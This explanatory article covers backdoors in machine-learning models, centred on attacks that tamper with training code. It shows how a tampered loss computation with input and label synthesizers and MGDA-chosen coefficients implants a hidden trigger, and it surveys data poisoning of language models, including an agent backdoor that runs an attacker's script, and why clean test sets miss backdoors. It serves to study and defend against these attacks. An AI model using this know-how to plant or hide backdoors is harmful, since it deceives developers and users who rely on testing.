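# Backdoors implanted by tampering with training code and loss computation

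## How a model is trained and what a backdoor is

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a machine learning model and that appears only on inputs with a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a face recognition system whose trigger was a pair of ordinary reading glasses. The system identified people wearing the glasses in front of the camera as one particular person, whom the attacker had picked beforehand. A different pair of glasses did not have this effect.

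The attacker in that experiment added false examples to the training data. An attacker can also leave the data unchanged and alter the software that trains the model on it.

### One training step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on its weights, numbers that start more or less random. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, each computed from a handful of examples. A beginner's tutorial from PyTorch, an open-source library for building and training neural networks, shows the whole procedure on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, such as coat, sandal and ankle boot. Each step in the tutorial uses four pictures.

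The step starts with the data loader, which reads four pictures and their labels from storage in shuffled order and stacks them into a batch. The loader's code comes with the library. The user normally sets only the batch size and whether to shuffle, although the loader described in PyTorch's *torch.utils.data* documentation also accepts a custom rule for the order of examples.

The training code transforms each picture before adding it to the batch. The tutorial only rescales the pixel values, using a function from torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images. Most image training also uses augmentation at this stage, which flips, crops or rotates pictures at random so that the network rarely gets exactly the same picture twice and generalises better. Augmentation routines mostly come from libraries too, though teams with unusual data write their own.

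The batch then goes through the model, which returns ten numbers for each picture, one per class. In the tutorial, the user builds the model from ready-made layers, but many real projects take a published design from somebody else's repository.

The training code then computes the loss, a single number that measures how wrong those outputs are. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy. If the model gives the correct label a probability $p$, the loss on that picture is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. The batch's loss is the average over its four pictures. In this kind of training, the label is used only to compute the loss.

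The loss formula itself is in the library, but large projects wrap a lot of their own code around it. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) found several loss computations, written for particular image and language tasks, in each of fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, which were then the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub. In transformers, the loss computation is part of each model's own code.

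Backpropagation follows. The framework works backwards through its record of the operations that led to the loss, the computational graph, and finds the gradient: for every weight, how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimizer, another library component, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \ell$$

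where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size, which the tutorial sets at 0.001. (It also uses momentum, which carries part of the previous steps over into the next one.)

The user writes the short loop that calls these parts in order. One pass over the clothing pictures takes 15,000 steps, and the average loss falls from 1.96 over the first thousand batches to 0.40 over the last thousand. After each pass, the loop measures the loss on validation pictures that it never trains on. By the fifth pass, this loss has fallen to 0.31.

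Even in a toy example, most of the code that determines the weights was written by someone other than the person who runs it. Industrial training relies even more on other people's code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe codebases that mix open-source projects with dozens of contributors, modules from commercial vendors, and proprietary code that passes through local or outsourced build tools. The optimizer applies whatever gradient it receives and cannot check whether that gradient came from the stored pictures and their true labels.

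### A second task behind the same outputs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor as a second task that the model learns alongside its proper one. The main task is what the owner trains the model to do, and the backdoor task is what the attacker secretly trains it to do on triggered inputs. Write $\theta^*$ for the backdoored model, $x$ for an ordinary input with correct label $y$, and $x^*$ for a triggered input with the attacker's label $y^*$. The model then satisfies both

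$$\theta^*(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad \theta^*(x^*) = y^*.$$

Engineers often train one network for several tasks, usually with a separate output layer for each. A backdoored model has only the output layer its owner specified, so the attacker's answers must come from the owner's list of labels. For example, a backdoored clothing classifier can label a coat as a sandal but cannot output a name.

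The false answer may vary with what the input really shows. Some backdoors work only on inputs from a single class. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) calls these partial backdoors.

Researchers evaluate a backdoor attack by the model's accuracy on its main task and by its backdoor accuracy, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Many papers call backdoor accuracy the attack success rate. It is hard to interpret without the same figure for a clean model. For example, if the attacker wants a two-way classifier to rate every triggered film review as positive, a clean classifier will already do so whenever the review really is positive.

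### Triggers that somebody adds and triggers that occur anyway

The plainest trigger is a pattern of pixels pasted onto an image. Li and colleagues write the operation as

$$T(x) = (1-m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

where $p$ is the pattern, $m$ is a mask with ones where the pattern goes and zeros elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Everything outside the mask stays as it was. The attacker has to do this to each image that should set off the backdoor, which requires access to the digital file. A physical trigger, such as the reading glasses or a sticker on a road sign, removes that requirement, but somebody still has to put the object in front of the camera.

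A semantic trigger is a feature that occurs naturally in some inputs. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give the example of an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. (Federated learning trains one shared model across many people's devices.) They also imagine an attacker who wants cars to mistake a certain roadside advertisement for a stop sign. With a backdoor, every car that runs the model would make this mistake, and the attacker would not have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards or do anything else. In text, the trigger can be a name. One of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's backdoored models rates film reviews as positive if they mention Ed Wood, a director famous for bad films. Reviewers who have never heard of the attack trigger this backdoor when they write his name.

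Papers differ on which triggers count as semantic. The 2018 paper includes a special hat that only the attacker owns, while Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov classify placed objects separately, as physical triggers. In practice, the distinction that matters is whether anyone has to act to trigger the backdoor when the model is in use.

The difference between pixel-pattern and semantic triggers matters because pixel patterns alone give an attacker little advantage. Even an untampered classifier has adversarial examples, which are inputs with small calculated changes that make it answer wrongly. Someone who can edit the input at the moment of use could often rely on those instead of tampering with training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues make this argument and conclude that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than such attacks. The argument doesn't apply to semantic triggers, which work without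 anyone editing the input.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction, between triggers an attacker must plant and triggers that occur on their own, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained language-model agents that operate a computer's command line and gave them a backdoor that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker must plant somewhere the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which would already be present on certain machines. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path, compared with 10.5% of prompts with the punctuation. These rates are not strictly comparable, because the path appeared in the user's own request and the punctuation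 in a block of pasted context.

### Data poisoning and BadNets

The older way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples to the stored training set or alters existing ones. In the standard illustration, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images, lit up one pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies false labels. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit would carry the trigger by accident. They then trained a standard network on the enlarged set.

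In one series of experiments, Gu and colleagues trained networks to classify triggered images of one digit as another, and tried all 90 pairs of digits with a single-pixel trigger. The networks gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 99.91% of triggered images. Their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without a backdoor, and for some pairs it was slightly lower. In a harder version, the trigger moved every digit up by one, so that a triggered 3 was classified as a 4. That network gave the attacker's answer on 99.44% of triggered images, and its clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without a backdoor. The first layer contained filters that responded specifically to the trigger, so the network had learned to detect it without any change to its design.

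They repeated the attack on a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. Each of the three backdoored detectors classified more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

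*BadNets* assumes that the attacker is a contractor who does all of the victim's training. Poisoning requires less control. Chen and colleagues' attacker knew nothing about the model or the other training data, yet achieved a success rate above 90% with about 50 poisoned samples in a set of roughly 600,000. Language models are vulnerable to similarly small numbers of poisoned samples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents made all of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

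Getting 250 documents into a corpus scraped from the web looks feasible but laborious. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts the chance that a comment planted on a web page survives into the training set at 0.13%, so an attacker who needs 250 would have to plant comments on a little under 200,000 pages.

What poisoning does to the training step is simple to write down. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theoretical study of backdoors in federated learning, gives the attacker's aim as the minimum of a sum,

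$$\sum_{(x,y)\in d} L(x,y) + \sum_{(x',y')\in b} L(x',y')$$

with $L$ for the loss, $d$ for the ordinary examples and $b$ for the backdoored ones. A poisoned dataset supplies the second term from storage, but the gradient would be the same if the training code made up those examples as it ran, from a dataset that is perfectly clean.

### Why good test results do not rule out a backdoor

Developers normally check a new model by measuring its accuracy on examples held back from training. These come from the same source as the ordinary training data, so they contain no pasted patterns or planted stickers. A backdoor that activates only on those patterns or stickers cannot lower the score, however reliable it is. *BadNets* notes that validation alone cannot detect the attack on its digit networks, because the validation images are clean.

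Semantic triggers can appear in a test set, but they have to be rare, because the main task and the backdoor task require different outputs on inputs that contain them, and a common trigger would noticeably lower the model's accuracy. Suppose one ordinary input in 100,000 contains the trigger. A random test set of 10,000 inputs will then have no triggers about nine times in ten, and if it has one, the resulting error lowers the measured accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. Retraining the same model without a backdoor, using a different random seed, can easily change its accuracy by more than that.

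The evidence from language models is similar. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. They write that tests on clean inputs give "no hint" of the backdoor.

This cover weakens if the backdoor noticeably lowers the model's accuracy on clean inputs. One of the three backdoored traffic-sign detectors in *BadNets*, which used a bomb sticker as its trigger, lost about three percentage points of average accuracy, and its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who could compare it with a detector trained without the backdoor might have become suspicious. A customer who outsources training usually has no such model for comparison, only a target accuracy that the model must reach.

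Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, show another way a backdoor can be detected. They altered a single pixel in every picture of one class, such as airplanes, and left the labels correct. When they altered the same pixel in pictures of another class, four of their six networks misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of those pictures. The training and validation curves looked just like those of a clean run, but the validation pictures had the altered pixel too. The attack was designed to make the networks rely on the pixel so heavily that they failed on unaltered airplanes, and an independent test set would have revealed this failure. Alberti and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker would not want it.

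Some backdoors cannot feasibly be found by testing a model's inputs and outputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that hires a dishonest firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, say in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of the secret key can produce. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who lacks the key and can only submit inputs and look at the outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof applies only to backdoors built in this way. It does not cover a backdoor triggered by a bright pixel in the corner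 of an image of a digit, and a tester who happened to try that pixel would see the effect immediately.

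## What counts as a training-code attack and what the attacker must know

Most of the backdoors described so far reached the model through its training data. In a training-code attack, the attacker instead alters software that runs during training. This software includes the data loader, the augmentation routines, the loss computation, the optimizer and the libraries beneath them. The attacker does not edit the stored dataset or the finished weights. The victim's optimizer puts the backdoor into the weights by following gradients that the attacker's code has distorted.

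Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call this code poisoning. Their attacker changes only the loss computation, leaving the optimizer, the architecture (the network's design) and the hyperparameters (settings such as step size and batch size) unchanged. A definition limited to the loss would exclude a tampered data loader, though, which can feed the same false examples into the training step slightly earlier.

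Other authors use the term "model poisoning". *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, applies it whenever the attacker can manipulate the training process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it when the attacker controls the model and its parameters.

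### How it differs from other ways to plant a backdoor

| Attack | What the attacker changes | When | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Examples in the stored training set | Before training | A way to get examples into the dataset |
| Training-code attack | Software that runs during training | Before training, with effect during it | A way to change code that the victim will run |
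| Weight tampering | The weights, in a file or in memory | After training | Write access to the model, and usually knowledge of its architecture |
| Architectural backdoor | The structure of the network | At the design stage or during training | Access to the design or the training environment |
| Compiler backdoor | The program that a compiler makes from the trained model | After training | Control of the compiler |

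A data poisoner has little control over training. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the attacker adds a small set of poisoned examples "and controls nothing else". This rules out changes to the architecture, optimizer or hyperparameters. A training-code attacker adds nothing to the stored dataset but can change how the code processes every example after loading it.

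*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) describes weight tampering as hard to carry out because it requires direct access to the model's internals. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) review several attempts in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*. One team searched for weights to alter in a face recognition system and reached a success rate of at most 50%, despite very heavy computation. Another team calculated that flipping 84 bits out of the 88 million in a network's weights would create a backdoor. They planned to flip the bits with rowhammer, a hardware flaw that lets one program corrupt another's memory on the same machine, but did not do so.

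Architectural backdoors are harder to tell apart from training-code attacks, because the code that defines a network also runs during training. An architectural backdoor is part of the network's structure and remains there when the model is used. A training-code attack leaves the structure as the owner specified it, so after training the backdoor exists only in the values of the weights.

A compiler translates a trained model into a program that runs efficiently on a given chip. *ImpNet* (2022) inserted backdoors at this stage that do not depend on the weights. The backdoors worked on 100% of triggered inputs and had no effect on clean ones. *ImpNet* also points out that compilation for training can be attacked. A compiler tampered with in this way counts as training code because it determines what the training job executes.

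To separate these attacks, suppose the owner retrains the model on the same stored data with a clean copy of the training code. A backdoor from poisoned data comes back. An architectural backdoor stays as long as the owner keeps the design, and a compiler backdoor returns when the owner runs the new model through the same compiler. Backdoors from tampered training code and from weight tampering both disappear, but with weight tampering, the weights were clean when the original training run ended.

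### Boundary cases

An augmentation library that changes labels in memory clearly falls within the definition, even though the model receives the same false examples as in data poisoning. The files on disk stay correct, and the false labels last only as long as the batch. However, some teams preprocess their data once and store the result for later runs. If the stored copy contains false labels, models trained on it will learn the backdoor even if the code is clean by then, so an attack that began in the code continues as data poisoning.

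Some teams also augment their data with a pretrained generator, a model that produces new examples. An attacker can put a backdoor into the generator by changing its weights, without editing any source code or directly changing the victim model's weights. It makes sense to count the generator as training code because it runs during training and determines what the victim's model learns from, although nobody can find the change by reading source code. Vassilev and colleagues list third-party models among the new kinds of dependency that AI development adds to the software supply chain. If the team generates the extra examples beforehand and saves them in the dataset, the attack is data poisoning.

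A random seed is the number from which software derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of examples. An attacker who rigs the random number generator has plainly altered training code. Replacing one seed with another is a less clear case, because the software still works as documented and the new seed is as legitimate as the old one. The replacement is an attack only if the attacker chose the seed for its effect on the model. To know that effect, he would normally have to run the training beforehand with the victim's data and settings.

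A training-code attack that tampers with randomness can also do harm without planting a backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite Dropout Attack, which manipulates dropout, a routine that switches off random parts of the network during training. The attack lowers the model's accuracy on classes the attacker chooses, and it is not a backdoor because it needs no trigger.

An attacker can alter training without editing code by changing a setting in a configuration file, such as the step size. Vassilev and colleagues discuss control of hyperparameters together with control of the training algorithm's source code. But a configuration file often also names the dataset, and an attacker who points it to a poisoned copy has carried out data poisoning, although anyone who inspects the original dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

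A cloud provider that trains a customer's model with code it has altered also meets the definition. Gao and colleagues put this case in a separate class, which they call outsourcing. The provider is in a much stronger position than someone who tampers with a public library, because it has the customer's data, can watch the run, and can test the finished model and retrain it if the backdoor is weak. It could also poison its copy of the data or edit the weights, and a customer who receives only the model could not easily tell which method it had used.

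### What the blind attacker knows

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (USENIX Security 2021) study an attacker who writes the malicious code before training starts. Unlike the provider, this attacker never sees the data the code will run on, the training run or the resulting model. They call this a blind attack.

While training runs, the attacker's code can use the model, the current batch, its labels and the loss function, but the attacker has to write that code without knowing any of these values in advance. The code can compute gradients but cannot apply them to the weights, because it has no access to the optimizer.

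The attacker does know the task, the architectures the victim might use and the general domain of the data. He needs to know the task because his false answers must come from the victim's list of labels. In their experiments on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov picked label 8, "hen". Some backdoors require more information. For example, to make a face-counting model identify four particular people, the attack code needs the identities of the people in each training photograph. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that the code could get these from the image's metadata or by running its own classifier.

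The likely architecture matters because many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which keep running statistics on each batch, and a batch of identically labelled pictures can distort those statistics. The attacker does not need to know the exact network, since the attack code can check for such layers when it runs and adjust, but he has to anticipate that they may be there.

The attacker must know the domain to choose a trigger that the model can learn. Where the trigger goes and how large it must be depend on what the pictures usually look like. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of Arctic photographs, in which white pixels do not work as a trigger because the model would have little to distinguish them from the white already there.

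### What the blind attacker does not know

The attacker does not have the training examples, so he cannot prepare false versions of them in advance. Instead, his code contains synthesizers, functions that turn any training example into a triggered input with a false label. In the film-review attack, the synthesizer replaces a random part of a review with the name Ed Wood and labels the result as positive. The attack therefore works even if no review in the dataset mentions Ed Wood.

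A blind attacker cannot tune the attack because he does not know the hyperparameters and cannot observe the training run. The main task and the backdoor task conflict, so the loss has to balance them, and the right weights depend on the data and the model. With bad weights, the model fails to learn one of the tasks. An attacker who controls training can try several settings and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot measure the accuracy of the models his code produces or correct the code afterwards. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the code calculates the weights during training.

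One of their experiments did use advance knowledge of the run. When they trained an ImageNet model from scratch, the attack code stayed inactive until the loss fell below 2, which saved computation. They could set that threshold beforehand because ImageNet training follows a known schedule. For less predictable training, they describe a version that uses the loss to estimate when the model is nearly finished.

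Without the finished model, the attacker cannot confirm that the backdoor exists or design a trigger to suit the model. Li and colleagues describe an earlier attack that takes a trained model and constructs a trigger to strongly activate particular neurons in it. A blind attacker must choose the trigger before the model exists. He may still see results the model's owner publishes, such as attendance figures from a face-counting system.

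In this kind of attack, the attacker has no access to the model but has to know roughly what kind of model it will be. Gao and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they write that the attack requires no knowledge of the model.

### What the attacker needs when the model is in use

If the trigger is a pixel pattern or a physical object, someone still has to supply it once the model is in use. The attacker must also find a system that runs a backdoored model. This is especially hard for a blind attacker, who may not know which organisations trained models with his code.

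Semantic triggers, such as Ed Wood's name, remove both requirements because they appear in ordinary inputs wherever the model is running, but the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor acts.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov list access when the model is used as optional for blind attacks but required for data poisoning. This advantage comes from the choice of trigger and has little to do with tampered code. They mention a poisoning attack from the same period that worked on inputs that already contained the trigger features. The file-path trigger that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026 also came from poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues overlook such triggers when they write that backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data.

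### Is this attacker weak or strong?

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call their attacker weaker than one who trains or edits the model, because he observes nothing. Security researchers count this in an attack's favour, since an attack that requires weaker assumptions is possible in more situations. Gao and colleagues agree that code poisoning requires the weakest assumptions of the six classes they compare, and add that it could affect the most victims. *Security of Language Models for Code* compares attackers by their control over training, and by that measure someone who manipulates the training process ranks above someone who only supplies data.

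Li and colleagues classify the attack as black-box, their category for attackers with the least access. This describes the attacker's own access but not his code's. A black-box attacker can normally only submit inputs to a model and read its outputs. The blind attacker cannot do even that, but his code runs inside the training job and can add a backdoor term to the loss on every batch, whereas a data poisoner usually controls only a small share of the examples. The blind attacker therefore knows little but has a great deal of influence over what the model learns. The rankings disagree mainly because some measure the attacker's information and others measure his control.

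None of them measures how hard the attack is to start. The attacker has to get malicious code into software that the victim trusts, whereas *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* points out that almost anyone can publish a repository on GitHub and wait for somebody to collect it as training data. But if a company trains on images from its own secure cameras, outsiders cannot easily poison those images, while the company probably still uses open-source training libraries. Li and colleagues describe in-house training on private data, in automated pipelines that only trusted administrators can enter, as typical of many industries.

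The claim about the number of victims is plausible but has little evidence behind it. Gao and colleagues make it because the attack tampers with low-level code in shared repositories. Their summary lists only two works on code poisoning, one of which deals with security flaws in machine learning frameworks more generally. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the popular frameworks have thousands of forks, which are copies that other people maintain and modify. A fork does not pick up a malicious change to the original until its maintainers merge it.

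What the attacker must know also limits the number of victims. Projects of every kind use a general-purpose data loader, so an attacker who tampers with it can assume very little about their tasks or data. An attacker who tampers with a loss computation written for sentiment analysis knows much more about the task, but fewer people use that code. One malicious change may reach every user of a library, but the backdoor will work only in models whose task and training data suit it.

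### Control of source code in the NIST taxonomy

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, treats predictive AI, such as classifiers, separately from generative AI, such as chatbots. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list six attacker capabilities. One is source code control, the ability to modify the learning algorithm's code, "such as the random number generator or any third-party libraries". Four others are control of the training data, control of the model's parameters, control of the test inputs, and the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because it means the attacker cannot set the labels of the poisoned examples.

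Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate class for training-code attacks. They write that an attacker who controls the source code can plant a backdoor, particularly when the victim outsources training. They discuss supply-chain cases such as Dropout Attack under model poisoning, and say that defending against an attacker who controls the training algorithm's source code or the hyperparameters "remains challenging".

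Their list for generative AI has only four capabilities: control of training data, query access, control of the model, and control of resources such as web pages that the model reads in use. It omits source code control, so a developer of language models who used it as a checklist would miss tampered training code. There is no technical reason for the omission, because language models, like predictive models, learn by minimising a loss that software computes. The chapter on generative AI mentions that AI inherits the weaknesses of the ordinary software supply chain, including its reliance on third-party code, but concentrates on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, such as data poisoning and model poisoning. A training-code attack starts as an ordinary software compromise and then exploits the way models learn, so it belongs in that chapter as much as in the one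 on predictive AI.

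## How a tampered loss computation implants a backdoor

Labels affect a model's weights only through the loss, so anyone who controls the loss computation can train the model to give answers that appear nowhere in the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's blind attack does this by replacing the owner's loss with a weighted sum of a loss for the main task and a loss for the backdoor task.

### The blind loss

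At each step, the training loop hands a batch to the loss code and gets one number back. The tampered code begins as the original did. It runs the model on the ordinary inputs $x$ and compares the outputs with the correct labels $y$:

$$\ell_m = L(\theta(x), y)$$

Here $L$ is whatever measure of error the owner chose, usually cross-entropy. The code then uses two synthesizers, $\mu$ for inputs and $\nu$ for labels, to make a triggered version of the batch with false labels:

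$$x^* = \mu(x), \qquad y^* = \nu(x, y)$$

These examples exist only in memory. The code runs the model again, this time on the triggered inputs, and computes a second loss:

$$\ell_{m^*} = L(\theta(x^*), y^*)$$

It returns the sum

$$\ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$$

where the coefficients $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ set how much each loss counts. The attacker can also add a third term that trains the model to defeat a particular detection method.

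Suppose the victim is training the clothing classifier, and the attacker wants it to label any picture with a white square in the corner as a sandal. Late in training, the model gives the correct label of an ordinary coat picture a probability of 0.9, so the main loss is about 0.11. If it gives "sandal" a probability of 0.001 on a copy of that picture with the white square added, the backdoor loss is about 6.9. With both coefficients at 0.5, the code returns a loss of about 3.5, nearly all of it from the altered copy, which is not in the dataset.

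The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so backpropagation from the returned number gives

$$\nabla \ell_{blind} = \alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_{m^*}.$$

The owner's unmodified training loop runs this backpropagation, and the unmodified optimizer updates the weights with the resulting gradients. Over many steps, the model learns to label ordinary coats as coats and coats with the trigger as sandals.

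The attack requires loss code that can run the model. A bare cross-entropy function receives only outputs and labels, so it cannot run the model on a triggered image. The large projects that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined give their loss code this ability. In fairseq and fast.ai, the loss functions receive the model along with the inputs and labels, and in transformers the loss computation is inside the model's code.

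### How the synthesizers make training examples

For a pixel-pattern backdoor, the input synthesizer pastes the pattern onto each picture, and the label synthesizer always returns the same label.

The label synthesizer can also compute an answer from the correct label. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a model to read two-digit numbers and gave it two backdoors, one that adds the digits and one that multiplies them. For a number $y$, the label synthesizers are

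$$\nu_{sum}(y) = (y \bmod 10) + (y \operatorname{div} 10), \qquad \nu_{mul}(y) = (y \bmod 10) \times (y \operatorname{div} 10)$$

where div is division without the remainder. A picture of 73 becomes a training example with the label 10 if it carries the addition trigger and 21 if it carries the multiplication trigger. The largest possible sum is 18 and the largest product 81, so every false answer is already on the owner's list of 100 labels.

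For a semantic trigger, the input synthesizer can add the feature to ordinary examples, as it did with Ed Wood's name in the film reviews. If the attacker also controls a file that ships with the code, such as a configuration file, the synthesizer can instead take ready-made examples from that file.

Some backdoor tasks also need a different loss formula. For the face-counting model, the backdoor task was to identify four people, and to output 0 if the picture showed none of them. More than 22,000 of the 22,424 training pictures showed none of the four, so a model could reach a low backdoor loss by always answering 0. The attack code countered this by dividing each picture's loss by the number of pictures in the batch with the same backdoor label, so that rare labels counted as much as common ones.

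### Why fixed coefficients are risky

A fixed pair of coefficients cannot suit every training run. The scale of the loss depends on the task. For example, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly has a cross-entropy of 0.69 with two classes and 6.9 with 1,000. Gradient size also depends on the architecture, and both losses and gradients change during training. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked federated learning in 2018, they combined the losses with fixed coefficients, but their attacker trained the model himself and could test the result.

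The difficulty appears even in a network with two weights. Suppose that at some step the main-task gradient is $(4, 1)$ and the backdoor gradient is $(-1, 1)$. Lowering the first weight then reduces the main loss but raises the backdoor loss.

With equal coefficients, the combined gradient is

$$0.5\,(4, 1) + 0.5\,(-1, 1) = (1.5, 1).$$

A small step against this combined gradient lowers each loss by roughly the step size times the dot product of the combined gradient and that loss's own gradient (the sum of their entry-by-entry products). If the dot product is negative, the loss rises. The dot product is $4 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1 = 7$ for the main loss and $-1 \times 1.5 + 1 \times 1 = -0.5$ for the backdoor loss, so the step makes the model better at its main task and worse at the backdoor task.

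If the two coefficients must sum to 1, any main-task coefficient between 0.15 and 0.4 lowers both losses at this step. Suppose the model has later nearly learned its main task, and the main-task gradient has shrunk to a tenth of its size, $(0.4, 0.1)$, while the backdoor gradient is unchanged. The main-task coefficient must then lie between about 0.64 and 0.87, so no single value lowers both losses at both steps.

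An attack with fixed coefficients can still succeed, because later training steps can undo the damage from a bad one. When the trigger is a pixel pattern, the main loss never includes triggered inputs, and a large enough network can learn both the main task and the backdoor task almost perfectly. The tasks' gradients still conflict during training because the same weights have to process both kinds of input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov attribute the conflict instead to the different labels that the tasks assign to triggered inputs. A semantic trigger can cause this more direct conflict if the dataset contains inputs with the trigger and their correct labels.

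### How MGDA chooses the coefficients

The attack code calculates new coefficients from the current gradients instead of using fixed ones. It does this with the Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA), a general method for minimising several quantities at once. *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* (Désidéri, 2012) introduced the method, with no connection to backdoors. *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) adapted it to neural networks that learn several legitimate tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used Sener and Koltun's implementation.

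For $k$ losses, MGDA looks for the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \nabla \ell_i \right\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1, \quad \alpha_i \ge 0$$

The constraints stop the algorithm from trivially setting every coefficient to zero and from giving a task a negative coefficient, which would train the model to do that task badly.

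In the example, let $\alpha$ be the main-task coefficient and $1 - \alpha$ the backdoor coefficient. The combined gradient is

$$\alpha\,(4, 1) + (1 - \alpha)(-1, 1) = (5\alpha - 1,\ 1)$$

and its squared length is $(5\alpha - 1)^2 + 1$. This is smallest at $\alpha = 0.2$, so the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined gradient is $(0, 1)$. Its product with each of the two original gradients is 1. A small step therefore lowers both losses by the same amount. The attacker pays for this with slower progress on the main task, whose loss falls only a seventh as fast as it did with equal coefficients.

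The losses fall equally for a geometric reason. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the tip of the combined gradient moves along the straight line between the tips of the two original gradients. The shortest combination $d$ reaches the point on this line nearest to zero, and if that point lies between the two ends, $d$ is perpendicular to the line. Its product with the difference between the gradients is then zero, so its products with the gradients themselves must be equal. For two tasks with gradients $g_m$ and $g_b$, the solution is

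$$\alpha = \frac{(g_b - g_m) \cdot g_b}{\| g_m - g_b \|^2}$$

cut off at 0 and 1. The cut-off matters when the gradients largely agree. If the backdoor gradient were $(1, 0.5)$, the formula would give a negative number, and MGDA would set the main-task coefficient to 0. The main loss would still fall, because a step that helps the backdoor task also helps the main task.

With three or more losses, Sener and Koltun use the Frank–Wolfe method, which finds the coefficients through repeated small corrections. It starts with equal coefficients, finds the task that the current combination would help least, and shifts some of the total weight to that task. The two-task formula determines how much to shift. The method needs only the dot products between pairs of gradients, so three losses require a three-by-three table, even if each gradient has millions of entries.

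Désidéri proved that MGDA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where some combination of the task gradients, with non-negative coefficients that sum to 1, equals zero. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other setting of its weights would lower one loss without raising another. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) states that every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto-stationary. However, a Pareto-stationary model need not be Pareto-optimal.

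MGDA doesn't guarantee that the model learns the backdoor. Suppose a clean model has learned its main task so well that the main-task gradient is exactly zero. MGDA looks for the shortest combined gradient, so it puts all the weight on the main task and gets a gradient of zero. The model is already Pareto-stationary, so MGDA stops and the backdoor never appears. In real training, the gradient comes from a random batch and is almost never zero, so the attack can continue. Still, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov go further than the theory when they call the blind loss "optimal".

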